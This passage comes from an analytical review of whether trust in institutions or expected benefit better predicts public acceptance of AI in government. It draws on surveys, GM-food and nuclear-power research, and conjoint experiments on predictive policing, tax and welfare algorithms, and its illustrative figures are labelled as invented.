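which is more than three times the correlation for trust in the office alone. If expected benefit correlates .50 with acceptance, it easily beats general trust and narrowly loses to AI-specific trust. The same people hold the same attitudes in both comparisons.

These numbers are invented but plausible. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of .52 between acceptance and confidence in institutions to develop and use AI. But general trust is weakly linked to opinions of AI in much larger samples than the British and Japanese ones. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analysed telephone interviews with 32,330 adults in 20 economies from the winter before the COVID-19 pandemic. Interviewers asked how much people trusted the national government, the military, the news media, scientists and business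 leaders to do what is right for the country. They also asked whether AI had mostly been good or bad for society, and 65% of those who chose an answer said good.

People with more trust in the five institutions were more likely to call AI good, but the effect was small. Trust, demographics, attitudes to science, exposure to science news and the economy the respondent lived in together explained only 14% to 19% of the variance in opinion. Rice and Wu predicted perceived societal benefit, not acceptance, and their data predate ChatGPT. Still, a survey this large should have shown a strong effect of general institutional trust on how people see AI if there was one.

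Supporters of the trust view can reply that what matters is trust specific to AI. In *Trust and Risk Perception*, a review of research on hazards, Siegrist (2019) notes that researchers have often questioned the importance of trust, and argues that the form of trust people rely on in a given situation matters too. Lotte might trust the government to pay her pension and still doubt that it can run an algorithm. Her answer about "the government" might also reflect her opinion of the party in power, which has little to do with tax audits. When Gillespie and colleagues asked about AI specifically in measuring both institutional trust and personal benefit, institutional trust was the stronger predictor.

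AI-specific trust also seems to stem from general trust. Rice and Wu quote the University of Melbourne group's earlier 17-country survey, which found "a strong association" between general trust in institutions and confidence in them to use and govern AI. That association would be hard to explain if AI-specific confidence merely reflected a liking for AI.

But general trust can account for only part of what AI-specific confidence predicts. If the two correlate .50, and general trust affects acceptance only by raising AI-specific confidence, then general trust would correlate .26 with acceptance (.50 × .52), half the .52 for AI-specific confidence. It would also account for only a quarter of the variance in that confidence. The rest might come from what people have heard about how institutions handle technology, which would support the trust view, but it might instead reflect how much they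 like AI.

The reply is right that researchers should ask about an official's competence with AI, which is more relevant to Lotte than her general opinion of the state. The existing questions do not measure this cleanly, though, because a "yes" also implies that AI will do good or is already safe. A better survey would ask whether the tax office would admit a mistake by its system, or whether a person could get a wrong decision reversed. People could answer yes or no to these questions regardless of how they feel about AI.

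### Trust in science and in companies in the United States

American surveys have also found links between trust and opinions of AI. *Ingredients of "a confusing cocktail"* (Li, Zheng and Xu, 2025) used data from 981 adults to test four explanations of public opinion: trust, ways of coping with a perceived threat from AI, media use, and knowledge. Trust was the strongest predictor, and people who trusted AI companies and science had more positive opinions. People who knew more about science had more negative ones. The study did not test perceived benefit, so it does not show whether trust predicts opinions better than benefit does.

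In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) compared trust in science with support for the further development of AI in a May 2024 survey of 1,330 American adults. The sample came from an online panel and matched the population on age, gender, education, region and race. Both scales had seven points. Each extra point of trust was associated with 0.22 more points of support, after controlling for experience with tools such as ChatGPT, attitudes to innovation and precaution, and demographics including religiosity and party. A person at the top of the trust scale would therefore be about 1.3 points more supportive than an otherwise similar person at the bottom.

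The survey measures trust in science with a single question about whether science can overcome almost any problem or creates new problems in place of old ones. The answer reflects a belief about what science achieves, and someone could think that scientists are honest and careful but still expect their inventions to cause trouble. Since AI is a product of science, this is close to a question about whether technologies like AI do more good than harm, so the result could support the benefit view just as well.

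Another question in the same survey may come closer to measuring trust in an institution. Respondents rated their agreement that "the innovators of Silicon Valley" should have the freedom to innovate while planning intelligently for side effects. Each extra point of agreement was associated with 0.38 more points of support for developing AI. Few people would give that freedom to companies they distrusted, but the statement also measures dislike of regulation and enthusiasm for new technology. As with the questions in the 47-country survey, tying trust more closely to AI makes that trust harder to separate from approval of AI.

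Palm and colleagues treated the belief that AI's benefits outweigh its risks as another outcome and did not use perceived benefit as a predictor. Trust in science predicted this belief with the same coefficient, 0.22. Their results are therefore compatible with trust affecting acceptance directly, with trust affecting it by making people expect more benefit, and with a general optimism about technology that raises trust, expected benefit and acceptance.

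How people view scientists may matter less for AI than for other fields. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) compared American views of AI with views of climate science and of science in general. Perceptions of scientists, together with political ideology, explained less of the variation in support for federal funding of AI than in support for funding the other two. Respondents also viewed AI scientists more negatively, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. People may see AI as the work of companies more than of scientists, in which case trust in science would be a weak predictor of whether they accept it.

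### Trust as a condition of governing AI

Robles and Mallinson (2025), in *Artificial intelligence technology, public trust, and effective governance*, argue that public trust is central to governing AI well. They use a 2018 American opinion survey, in which people saw promise in AI but also had significant concerns about it, to develop a framework for AI governance. They find society divided over whether to accept AI, including in public administration. The framework explains why governments should care about trust, but it does not compare trust with expected benefit as a predictor of who accepts AI.

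The OECD likewise treats trustworthiness as a precondition for using AI effectively and responsibly in the public sector. It identified public resistance as a potential challenge in almost half of the government AI uses it reviewed, and attributes some of the concern to earlier failures of automated decision-making.

Trust could be necessary in this sense even if benefit predicted approval better in every survey. The promise of catching more cheats might win over most taxpayers before the audit system starts. But an honest taxpayer whom the system wrongly selects gets paperwork and worry instead of a benefit. If she still accepts the system, it may be because she believes the tax office will review her case fairly and clear her.

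## The view that benefit and trust are not independent causes

Lotte may expect the audit system to catch real cheats only because the tax office told her it would and she trusts the office. Her expected benefit then comes from her trust, so comparing the two as predictors means comparing a cause with its own effect. Or she may just like the idea of computers checking tax returns and so answer any question about the system or the people who run it favourably, in which case neither her answer about benefit nor her answer about trust explains her approval.

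Researchers developed two models of how trust and expected benefit are related in studies of gene technology and genetically modified (GM) food, years before surveys about AI became common. In the causal-chain model, trust affects how much benefit people expect, which in turn affects their acceptance. In the general-attitude model, which researchers often call associationist, people's overall attitude to the technology influences their answers about both benefit and trust.

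### Trust as a source of expected benefit

People who can't test a modified crop themselves learn about its benefits from the companies and scientists who work on it, so how much they believe should depend on how much they trust those sources. Siegrist (2000), in *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits*, tested this idea with a survey of 1,001 Swiss citizens aged 18 to 74. Siegrist expected people who trusted the institutions using gene technology to see more benefit and less risk in it, and expected those two perceptions to determine acceptance, so trust would affect acceptance only indirectly. The model fitted the answers very well for both women and men.

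An invented example shows what such a chain does to a regression. Let a rise of one standard deviation in trust raise expected benefit by 0.5 standard deviations, and let the same rise in benefit raise acceptance by 0.6. The total effect of trust on acceptance is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and this is also the correlation between them. A regression that includes both predictors gives

benefit: (.60 − .30 × .50) / (1 − .50²) = .60

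trust: (.30 − .60 × .50) / (1 − .50²) = 0

If trust affects acceptance only by raising the benefit people expect from AI, a regression that controls for expected benefit will show an effect of zero for trust, because it compares people who expect the same benefit. A government that became more trusted would still increase acceptance, so the zero would not mean that trust doesn't matter.

In the Swiss results, women reported more trust than men but saw less benefit in gene technology and accepted it less. Trust therefore cannot be the only thing that determines how much benefit people expect. The result is also hard to reconcile with the general-attitude model, because if a single liking for gene technology determined all the answers, women should also have trusted its users less.

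### A general attitude behind both answers

The strongest challenge to the causal chain came from Britain, where GM food had become controversial. In *Trust in Risk Regulation*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005) compared the two models on three separate sets of survey data. They concluded that trust in the regulation of GM food expressed how acceptable people found it, rather than causing them to accept it. People's general good or bad feeling about GM food accounted for much of the overlap among their answers on risk, benefit, trust and acceptability.

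For example, someone who finds GM food repellent may never have thought about the food regulator. When an interviewer asks whether she trusts it, she might go by her feeling about the food, reason that a good regulator would have stopped it, and give a low score.

*Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (2003) found something similar when people received information about GM food. Their attitudes to the food appeared to determine how much they trusted the source, and that trust did not appear to influence how they reacted to the information. Someone who dislikes a technology may well doubt the motives of a person who praises it. However, the study concerned trust in sources of information, and people may form an opinion of an unfamiliar source more quickly than they revise their opinion of a familiar institution such as a tax office.

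Boecker and Nocella (2006), in *A Critical Account of the Relationship between Institutional Trust, Risk Perception, and Technology Acceptance*, added a conceptual objection. Trust plays a part in a decision only when a person already perceives some risk, so perceived risk can't simply result from trust. Their consumer surveys in Italy and Germany supported the general-attitude model. The conceptual objection is weaker against the claim that trust affects acceptance through perceived benefit, because Lotte could see no danger in the audit system and still depend on the tax office's word that it catches more cheats.

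In a second invented example, acceptance itself drives the answers. Let it correlate .80 with perceived benefit and .50 with trust, and let benefit and trust have nothing else in common. They will then correlate .80 × .50 = .40 with each other, and a regression gives

benefit: (.80 − .50 × .40) / (1 − .40²) = .71

trust: (.50 − .80 × .40) / (1 − .40²) = .21

Neither benefit nor trust causes acceptance here, yet benefit looks more than three times as important as trust, and both coefficients would be highly significant in a large sample. Benefit has the larger coefficient only because answers to the question about it reflect more of the approval that people already feel.

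### How far the GM food findings go

The evidence for the general-attitude model is more mixed than its supporters' conclusions suggest. In an earlier study, *Trust in authorities monitoring the distribution of genetically modified foods*, Boecker and Nocella surveyed people in Germany by internet and mail to test whether their answers about trust in public authorities were independent of their attitudes to GM food. Trust was correlated with perceived benefits and risks, but only moderately on average. So people's trust in the authorities was at least partly separate from their opinion of the food.

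*A differentiated account of the role of trust in consumers' acceptance* (Boecker, 2008) draws on 60 German interviews in which the interviewer kept asking why each answer mattered to the person. Trust played only a small role in how people judged the consequences of GM food, and those likely to accept it mentioned trust significantly less often than those unlikely to accept it. These findings count against the idea that acceptance depends on trust, but people often don't mention trust until they feel the lack of it. For example, a patient who trusts her doctor will explain her choice of treatment by talking about the treatment rather than the doctor.

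In the later review of research on trust and hazards, Siegrist concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group of people. Siegrist also concedes that most studies use surveys, which reveal little about causes, and calls for experiments on whether trust shapes people's attitudes to a technology or results from them. This partly defends the causal chain. Perhaps Swiss respondents relied on trust because they had no firm opinion of gene technology, while the British had made up their minds about GM food and judged the regulators accordingly. If so, each model would be right about different people, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

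Experiments on carbon capture, which stores carbon dioxide instead of releasing it into the air, support part of the chain. *Competence-Based and Integrity-Based Trust as Predictors of Acceptance* (2009) tested how people react when an organisation supports or opposes the technology. The organisation's position affected perceived risks, perceived benefits and acceptance more when people had high trust in its competence. A general attitude to carbon capture can't easily explain that difference.

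Trust in an organisation's competence therefore gave more weight to whatever it recommended, rather than raising expected benefit by itself. A trusted organisation that opposed a system could presumably lower acceptance. If Lotte trusts the data protection authority and it criticises the audit system, her trust may make her expect less benefit from the system. By contrast, an organisation's position affected acceptance more when people had little trust in its integrity. A simple chain from trust to benefit to acceptance does not predict this.

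### What a single survey can decide

A survey that questions each person once can rule out the strictest version of each model. If trust affects acceptance only through benefit, the correlation between trust and acceptance must equal the product of the other two correlations. This holds in the first invented survey (.50 × .60 = .30) but not in the second, where the product is .32 (.40 × .80) and the actual correlation is .50. If acceptance drives the answers about trust and benefit, and nothing else links them, the correlation between trust and benefit must equal the product of the other two. This holds in the second survey (.50 × .80 = .40) but not in the first, where the product is .18 (.30 × .60) and the actual correlation is .50.

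Neither test rules out a slightly different model. The causal chain fits the second survey perfectly if trust also affects acceptance directly. The direct effect is then .21 and the indirect effect is .40 × .71 = .29, which add up to .50. The first survey also fits a chain that runs backwards. People who approve of the system may persuade themselves that it is useful (.60), and then trust the tax office more for running something useful (.50), which again gives .60 × .50 = .30.

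Noise weakens the tests further. If half the variation in the first survey's benefit answers were noise, trust's coefficient would rise from 0 to .17, and the strict chain would seem to fail even though it was true.

A pollster with room for only one question can use a regression to choose between benefit and trust. A regression can also show whether asking about trust improves a prediction that already uses benefit. But it can't show what would happen if trust rose. The coefficient of trust is zero in the invented survey where building trust raises acceptance, and .21 in the one where building trust has no effect.

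The same doubt applies to the real surveys of AI. A causal chain would not make general trust the stronger predictor in the British and Japanese data, but a general attitude could have inflated benefit's lead there. It could also have inflated the lead of institutional trust in the 47-country path model.

### Attitudes to AI and trust in technology companies

If people's general attitude to AI influences their trust, those who like AI should report more trust in institutions closely associated with it, and the effect should be weaker for institutions less associated with it. *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a rough check. In autumn 2024, the researchers surveyed adults in seven European countries and in Australia, Brazil, Japan, South Africa and the United States. They kept only the 11,259 respondents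 who used smart or AI-driven technology, such as ChatGPT or a robot vacuum cleaner.

Respondents rated their trust in AI in general, in companies developing AI, and in social media giants. Cvetkovic and colleagues predicted each kind of trust from positive attitudes to AI, confidence in learning to use it, and how far new technologies met people's psychological needs. One of those needs is feeling connected to others, which they measured with statements such as one saying that new technologies had brought the respondent closer to people who matter to them. The table shows the standardised coefficients, averaged over the twelve countries, which are weighted equally.

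| Trust in | Positive attitude to AI, average | Lowest and highest country | Countries where significant | Feeling connected through technology, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | .33 | .21, .41 | 12 | .29 |
| Companies developing AI | .24 | .06, .35 | 11 | .30 |
| Social media giants | .14 | .00, .23 | 8 | .32 |

The coefficient for attitudes to AI falls by more than half from the top row to the bottom, as the general-attitude model predicts. Feeling connected through technology predicts all three kinds of trust about equally well, so the fall isn't due to poor answers to the question about social media companies. The fall is more notable because the questionnaire listed Google as an example in both groups of companies.

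A supporter of the causal chain can read the same figures as a sign that trust affects how people see AI, rather than the reverse. Trust in OpenAI or Microsoft should affect those views more than trust in Facebook does, because OpenAI and Microsoft are better known for making AI. Before the analysis, Cvetkovic and colleagues chose to treat trust as the outcome, but they also cite earlier research in which people who distrusted corporations in general had more negative attitudes to AI.

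The labels are a further complication, because the scale of positive attitudes includes the statement that AI has many beneficial applications, which Pickering and colleagues used to measure perceived benefit. It also includes the statement that much of society will benefit from a future full of AI. The coefficients in the table could therefore equally mean that people who expect AI to do good trust the companies behind it. A survey could separate perceived benefit from attitude only by asking about benefits specific enough that someone who dislikes AI could still acknowledge them, for example whether the audit system would find more unpaid tax.

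### Evidence for the chain in China and the United States

*Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026) comes closer to testing the causal chain, though it measures trust in machines rather than in institutions. It analyses face-to-face interviews with 6,617 people from across China. Respondents rated how acceptable they found eleven applications, from household robots to AI in public services. They also rated how competent, well-meaning and honest they thought automated systems were, and how ready they were to trust them in general.

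Perceived benefit was the strongest predictor of acceptance, with a coefficient of .30, and all four kinds of trust predicted it. The belief that automated systems have integrity raised perceived benefit by .16, which gives an indirect effect on acceptance of .16 × .30 = .05. Its direct effect was .06, so a little under half of its total effect came through perceived benefit. The share was about the same for the belief that the systems are competent.

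Neither model predicts the findings on perceived risk. People who were more inclined to trust automated systems saw both more benefit and more risk in AI, and people who saw more risk accepted AI slightly more. If trusting people simply liked AI, they should have seen less risk in it. Ding and colleagues suggest that trust makes people pay more attention to AI, including its dangers. They also suggest that people may worry less about known risks when they believe the government has AI under control. Institutional trust would then play a role that their questions did not measure.

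A more mundane explanation is that respondents may tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes, which would raise the scores for benefits, risks and trust alike. The analysis also left out more than a third of the valid interviews because those respondents answered "do not know" to important questions. According to the institutional trust view, these are the people who should rely most on trust.

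*In AI We Trust* (2025) does address institutional trust, using a national survey of American adults to study how far they trusted the main actors to manage AI responsibly. People with more trust supported AI more, partly because they saw its risks and benefits differently and partly for reasons the model did not capture. This pattern fits a causal chain in which trust affects acceptance both directly and through perceived risks and benefits, but it also fits a general attitude toward AI that shapes all of these responses. The link between trust and support differed between liberals and conservatives, which suggests that Americans have begun to see AI in political terms. If that continues, AI may come to resemble GM food in Britain, where people had already formed an opinion of the technology before they were asked about the regulator.

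### Studies that question the same people more than once

Asking the same people again helps because a cause has to come before its effect. If a survey questions the same people in spring and autumn, researchers can test whether trust in spring predicts expected benefit in autumn, after accounting for the benefit people already expected in spring. They can then run the same test with benefit and trust swapped. Repeating a survey with new respondents does not allow this. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compared two samples of about 1,500 Swiss adults, from early 2022 and summer 2023, and found that the share calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%. The comparison shows that acceptance fell, but not whether it fell most among people who had trusted institutions least.

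Even a true panel, which follows the same people, can mislead. Some people are always more trusting and more hopeful than others, which can make trust in spring predict expected benefit in autumn even when neither influences the other. Fu, Ouyang and Wu (2026) addressed this problem in *How trust prospectively predicts perceived fairness and learning motivation*, for which they surveyed 450 Chinese students three times about AI teaching assistants. Their model separates each student's usual level from departures from it. Applied to Lotte, it would test whether she expects more benefit than is usual for her after a period in which she trusted the tax office more than usual.

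The panel study with the most suitable questions is about nuclear power. *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Visschers and Siegrist, 2013) measured trust, perceived benefit, perceived risk and acceptance in 790 Swiss people five months before the 2011 Fukushima disaster and again directly after it. According to *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*, trust strongly affected perceived risks and benefits at both times, and through them acceptance. Because this pattern appeared in both surveys, it is unlikely to be an accident of one. But a general attitude to nuclear power would also make the answers correlate both times, and two surveys can't show whether trust or expected benefit changed first between them.

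Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries three times for *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*. People with consistently higher political trust, especially trust in the European Union, had much more positive attitudes to AI and fewer negative ones. This is better evidence for general trust than the British and Japanese regressions. Part of the difference may be technical, because averaging a person's answers over three surveys reduces noise. If half the variation in a single answer is noise, averaging three answers raises a correlation by about a fifth.

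The questions about political trust don't mention AI, so liking AI is less likely to have influenced people's answers. But the result still describes stable differences between people, not what happens when someone's trust changes. A generally hopeful person might trust the EU and welcome AI without either opinion affecting the other.

Beliefs about AI can also affect political trust. Researchers at LMU Munich and the University of Vienna showed that seeing AI as replacing human workers makes people less satisfied with democracy, according to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes toward democracy*. In another experiment, descriptions of AI's benefits raised trust in government. In both cases, beliefs about what AI does changed confidence in institutions, which is the reverse of the causal chain from trust to beliefs about AI.

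Panel studies of AI users suggest that benefit may also come before trust in the systems themselves. Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed American employees three times and distinguished three kinds of trust: calculative trust, based on weighing benefits against drawbacks; knowledge-based trust; and emotional trust. Calculative trust led to knowledge-based trust, which led to emotional trust. Employees may therefore start by working out what an AI tool does for them and later come to trust it for other reasons.

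Early trust also has some lasting influence on use. In *From "usefulness" to "dependence"* (2026), trust in generative AI predicted people's intention to keep using it about 18 months later, with a coefficient of .40, but explained only about 15% of the variance. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) shows how benefit and trust could be compared more fairly. It used four questions each to measure usefulness and trust among employees of an American state transport department, before they received Microsoft's assistant Copilot and again after eight weeks.

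These employees could learn from their own work whether the assistant helped them. Lotte could go years without any such experience of the audit system if it never selected her return. Her expectations would depend largely on what the tax office and its critics told her. The causal chain is therefore more plausible for AI that institutions use on people than for tools that people use themselves.

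## What experiments find when benefits and safeguards are varied

Surveys can't easily separate benefit from trust because people who like AI tend to answer questions about both favourably. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people read. Suppose a thousand taxpayers like Lotte read a description of the audit system, and researchers add a sentence for a random half of them: "The system finds twice as much unpaid tax as human auditors do." Both halves will have about the same mix of enthusiasts and sceptics, so if those who read the added sentence approve clearly more, the sentence caused the difference.

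### What researchers can and cannot assign

Researchers can choose which description of a benefit, a safeguard or the body running a system each participant is given, but they can't assign trust. If they tell Lotte that independent experts check the audit program, she may not believe it or may have already assumed it, and in either case her trust in the tax office doesn't change.

This makes it risky to compare the effect of a benefit with the effect of a safeguard. In one of the path models from the invented survey of a thousand taxpayers, a rise of one standard deviation in trust raised acceptance by .45, and the same rise in expected benefit raised it by .36. Imagine that a sentence about unpaid tax raises expected benefit by half a standard deviation, while a sentence about expert checks raises trust by only a tenth. The effects on acceptance are then

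benefit sentence: 0.5 × .36 = .18

safeguard sentence: 0.1 × .45 = .045

so the benefit sentence looks four times as powerful, although trust matters more. The safeguard sentence would also be very hard to detect. For an 80% chance of finding an effect, each group needs roughly 15.7 people divided by the square of the effect. That is about 480 people per group for the benefit sentence and 7,700 for the safeguard sentence, more than most survey experiments recruit in total.

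Trust can therefore matter even when people respond weakly to a safeguard. Their response still shows what effect a tax office could expect from publishing that sentence, which may be what the office wants to know.

### Choosing between two algorithms

*The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception* (König, Felfeli and colleagues, 2022) reports two conjoint experiments with more than 3,000 people in Germany. In the first, about 600 people imagined that their local police would use an algorithm to predict burglaries. On each of ten screens, they chose one of two versions of the algorithm or no algorithm. The versions differed in four features, each with three levels.

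| Feature | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglaries predicted, out of 100 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Transparency | Only the software company knows how it works | The police know how it works in general | Independent experts test it |
| Stakeholder involvement | None | Stakeholders give their opinion | Stakeholders are asked for consent |
| Yearly cost per household | €6 | €12 | €18 |

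The researchers used the choices to estimate how much each level adds to an algorithm's appeal, or "utility". Each extra burglary predicted out of 100 added about 0.15. Letting the police see how the algorithm works added about 0.68, the same as predicting 4.5 more burglaries. People valued transparency and stakeholder involvement but readily gave them up for better predictions. The average respondent preferred no algorithm to one that predicted 5% of burglaries with no safeguards, but preferred an equally opaque algorithm to none if it predicted 10%.

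The model turns differences in utility into probabilities. Take an opaque algorithm that predicts 15% of burglaries and one that predicts 5% but is open to the police. The opaque one leads by 10 × 0.15 − 0.68 = 0.82, and the probability of choosing it over the other is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−0.82)) = .69

so about three in ten choices would still go to the transparent algorithm, although it predicts only a third as many burglaries. Some of those choices may be careless clicks. König and colleagues conclude that people trade away safeguards for "small effectiveness gains", but 4.5 points is small only in one sense. For an algorithm that predicts 5% of burglaries, it nearly doubles the number.

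The strength of a safeguard hardly affected how much people valued it. They valued testing by independent experts no more than letting the police inspect the algorithm themselves, and being asked for consent no more than being asked for an opinion. If they were thinking about who could catch a biased or careless police force, they should have valued the independent experts more. They seem to have responded to there being a safeguard without considering what it would achieve.

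The second experiment, with 2,661 people, added an algorithm that predicts who will develop skin cancer and so needs closer screening. König and colleagues also randomly assigned people to see algorithms with low detection rates (5, 10 or 15%) or high ones (85, 90 or 95%). The results were similar for burglary and skin cancer. People valued transparency as much as about 4 percentage points of detection when the rates were low, and just over 6 when they were high.

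These choices show that people prefer a system that works better, but they don't establish whether people want the benefit for themselves or for others. The researchers read the choices as self-interest, since people seem to care mainly about results. But a person may want fewer burglaries for her neighbours' sake, and people who said security or health was especially important to them did not make consistently different trade-offs.

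The measure of effectiveness also leaves out false alarms, which safeguards are partly meant to limit. A detection rate covers only the burglaries that an algorithm foresees. Similarly, an audit program that flagged every taxpayer would detect all the cheats, but it would also flag all the honest taxpayers. The instructions did warn that an opaque algorithm could hide biases, such as working less well in some districts, but no screen showed how many people would be wrongly suspected. Respondents might have given up more for transparency if they had seen that number.

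### Judging algorithms in general

Wenzelburger, König and colleagues (2022) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Algorithms in the public sector. Why context matters*. They also report on 2,661 people from a German online panel, with the same two uses and the same high and low detection rates, so this is almost certainly the same survey. After people compared the example algorithms, the researchers asked how far they supported using such algorithms in policing or medicine at all, rather than leaving decisions entirely to humans, and combined four answers into a scale from 0 to 1.

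Support barely changed when people saw algorithms that detected about 90% of cases instead of about 10%. Average support rose from 0.60 to 0.63 for policing and from 0.64 to 0.66 for skin cancer. Neither rise was quite statistically significant, though most of the regressions that adjusted for other differences between people estimated a significant rise of 0.03.

Support varied more with people's existing attitudes. It was higher among those who cared more about security or health, which the researchers call the personal importance of the problem, and among those who trusted the institutions involved. For policing, these were parliament, the courts, the police and the public administration. For skin cancer, they were the health ministry, the health system, doctors and hospitals. Personal importance and trust both had standardised coefficients between .10 and .15 for both uses.

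Wenzelburger and colleagues conclude that performance matters much less than how important people consider security or health. They compare the 0.03 for performance with support that is roughly 0.2 higher among people who gave security or health the highest possible importance than among those who gave it the lowest. Few people are at those extremes, so a difference of one standard deviation is a fairer comparison. The following figures are each coefficient multiplied by the standard deviation of its answers.

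| Difference | Support for predictive policing | Support for skin cancer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate of about 90% instead of 10% | +.03 | +.03 |
| Importance of security or health, one standard deviation higher | +.03 | +.03 |
| Trust in the institutions, one standard deviation higher | +.03 | +.03 |
| Technophobia, one standard deviation higher | −.09 | −.06 |

An ordinary difference in trust between two people thus goes with about the same difference in support as a ninefold improvement in the algorithm. This is striking mainly because people responded so weakly to the improvement. The association between trust and support is also modest, and close to the one for trust in government in the British and Japanese surveys before those regressions included attitudes to AI.

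The experiment randomized only the detection rate, so people who trust the police may support predictive policing for other reasons, such as liking order or respecting experts. A liking for AI is a less likely explanation here than in surveys that ask about trust in institutions to use AI, because the trust questions did not mention algorithms and the regressions controlled for general unease about technology. But among people who spent longer than the median time on the introduction, the association between trust and support for predictive policing was significant only when the researchers left out how much transparency people wanted from government.

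The survey also provides weak evidence that personal benefit matters. People who were very worried about skin cancer scored 0.09 higher on support for the algorithm than people who were not worried at all. They presumably had more to gain from early detection, or felt that they did. For burglary, worry made no clear difference, though people who thought a break-in more likely were somewhat more supportive.

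### How the same people can give both answers

Respondents who see two algorithms side by side can tell that predicting 15 out of 100 burglaries is better than predicting 5. When they later decide whether the police should use algorithms at all, they have no second number for comparison and may not know whether predicting 10% of burglaries is a poor result or an impressive one. Wenzelburger and colleagues suggest that people without such a frame of reference rely on things they can judge, such as whether burglary is a serious problem and whether the police deserve their trust.

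The conjoint experiment contains evidence for this. If each percentage point of detection were worth 0.15 wherever it fell on the scale, then an algorithm that detects 90% of cases would have a lead of

80 × 0.15 = 12

over one that detects 10%. The odds of choosing it over no algorithm would be about 160,000 times as high, and practically nobody would turn it down. Yet König and colleagues found that people who saw only the poor algorithms were no more inclined to reject them all than people who saw only the excellent ones. Respondents used the detection rate to rank the options on the screen, and hardly at all to decide whether the options were good enough.

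Giving people a benchmark may not be enough to change how they choose. In the first conjoint experiment, König and colleagues told half the respondents that a human expert predicts 2.1% of burglaries, and kept only those who could recall the figure. Even the worst algorithm was more than twice as good as the expert, but these respondents chose almost exactly as the others did. Perhaps people compare an option only with others they could choose instead, and the human expert was never one of the options.

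The later question was also broader than the earlier choices. After seeing several designs with different costs and safeguards, each person gave an opinion on algorithms in policing or medicine in general. Someone disappointed by those designs could still be in favour because they expected better ones. The 0.03 may therefore understate how much support would change if people judged one particular system and knew how well it performed.

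The two results describe different situations. The conjoint respondents compared systems, as a ministry does when it chooses between two bids for an audit program. If the ministry asked the public, most people would probably favour the program that works better. Lotte, however, hears about only one program with one success rate, and whether she approves may depend more on how much she cares about tax fraud and what she thinks of the tax office. The evidence for benefit is therefore stronger when people compare systems. A described benefit counts for less when they judge a use of AI by itself, so trust could matter there, but this doesn't prove that it does.

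### Described benefits and missing safeguards in the United Kingdom

People may respond more to benefits they can picture, such as a faster tax refund, than to abstract detection rates. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) described concrete benefits to 1,198 people in the United Kingdom and also told some of them about serious drawbacks. Each person read three scenarios in random order, about tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions, and imagined that their country worked that way.

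For each scenario, each person read one of five versions, chosen at random. In the first, human officials did the work. In the second, AI did it with clear benefits. The other three repeated the text about benefits and added a paragraph about one problem: nobody could tell how the AI reached its decisions (opacity), the state could no longer manage without it (dependency), or people could hardly challenge its decisions (lack of appeal).

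Reading about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, about a third of a standard deviation. But it also strengthened people's sense that they were losing control over government decisions, from 4.14 to about 4.50.

This is limited experimental evidence that benefit can lead to trust. One of the two trust statements says that people can trust the government to make "quick and good decisions". The tax scenario with human officials describes tedious checks, mistakes and late refunds, while the one with AI describes checks that take seconds. A respondent who agrees more with that statement may just be repeating what she read about speed. If agreement rose by one point on that statement and stayed the same on the other, which is about acting in citizens' best interests, the average would rise by the 0.5 points that the researchers found.

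The comparison also combines AI with better service. Wuttke and colleagues did not test equally fast human officials, so people may have welcomed the quick refunds without caring that AI produced them. This is less of a problem for the benefit view, which predicts that people care about results, than for any claim that using AI increases trust in government.

The problems had much larger effects. Adding a paragraph about any of the three more than reversed the gain in trust from reading about the benefits, leaving trust in government below its level in the human version. The sense of lost control rose to between 5.36 and 5.43, and between 66% and 71% of respondents wanted less AI. These answers refer to the imagined country, where AI already did the work, so respondents who wanted less AI did not necessarily want none.

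This appears to strongly support the view that oversight matters more than benefit. Respondents knew that refunds would arrive sooner but still wanted less AI when they read that no one could check or correct it. In a trial run with 301 other people, those who read about the lack of appeal were also less likely to agree that they could effectively challenge an unfair decision by the state. That belief is closer to trust in a particular procedure than a general liking for AI is.

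However, the added paragraphs describe more than a missing safeguard. In the tax scenario about dependency, the office has laid off many of its auditors, the system has made systematic errors with self-employed people, and nobody left has the expertise to find the cause. The version about opacity has a manufacturer who "stubbornly refuses" to disclose how the system learned, and critics who warn that it could favour the wealthy. The version about appeals ends with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Describing harm is closer to reporting a failure than to varying a rule, and respondents may have reacted to the errors, the layoffs or the tone. The experiment can't separate these effects from that of the missing safeguard.

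The benefits and problems also differ in strength, since a somewhat faster refund is a mild benefit and a state losing control to its own software is a severe problem. A scenario in which AI found billions in unpaid tax but a minor form of appeal was missing might have reversed the ranking.

People read each scenario for at least 30 seconds and then answered immediately, so the experiment does not show how long such reactions last. Some effects of information do last. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) reports that factual information about AI shifted American workers' views on its use in government, and the researchers measured those views in a later survey.

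### Whether adding a safeguard raises approval

Wuttke and colleagues showed how people respond when they read that safeguards are missing, but did not include a version in which the government had put good safeguards in place. *Algorithmic governance* (Hillo, Vento and Erkkilä, 2025) reports a Finnish experiment that comes closer to this. The researchers presented automated decision-making in child protection services to 3,245 citizens and 842 senior public administrators, varying how transparent the algorithm was and how much discretion human officials kept. Transparency and human discretion each increased perceived legitimacy in both groups.

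The effects were larger among administrators. They know from their work that discretion lets an official notice, for example, when a family's circumstances don't fit the categories in a form. A citizen who has never dealt with child protection may see less reason to care about discretion. If the same holds elsewhere, officials who judge by their own reactions will overestimate how much a safeguard raises public acceptance.

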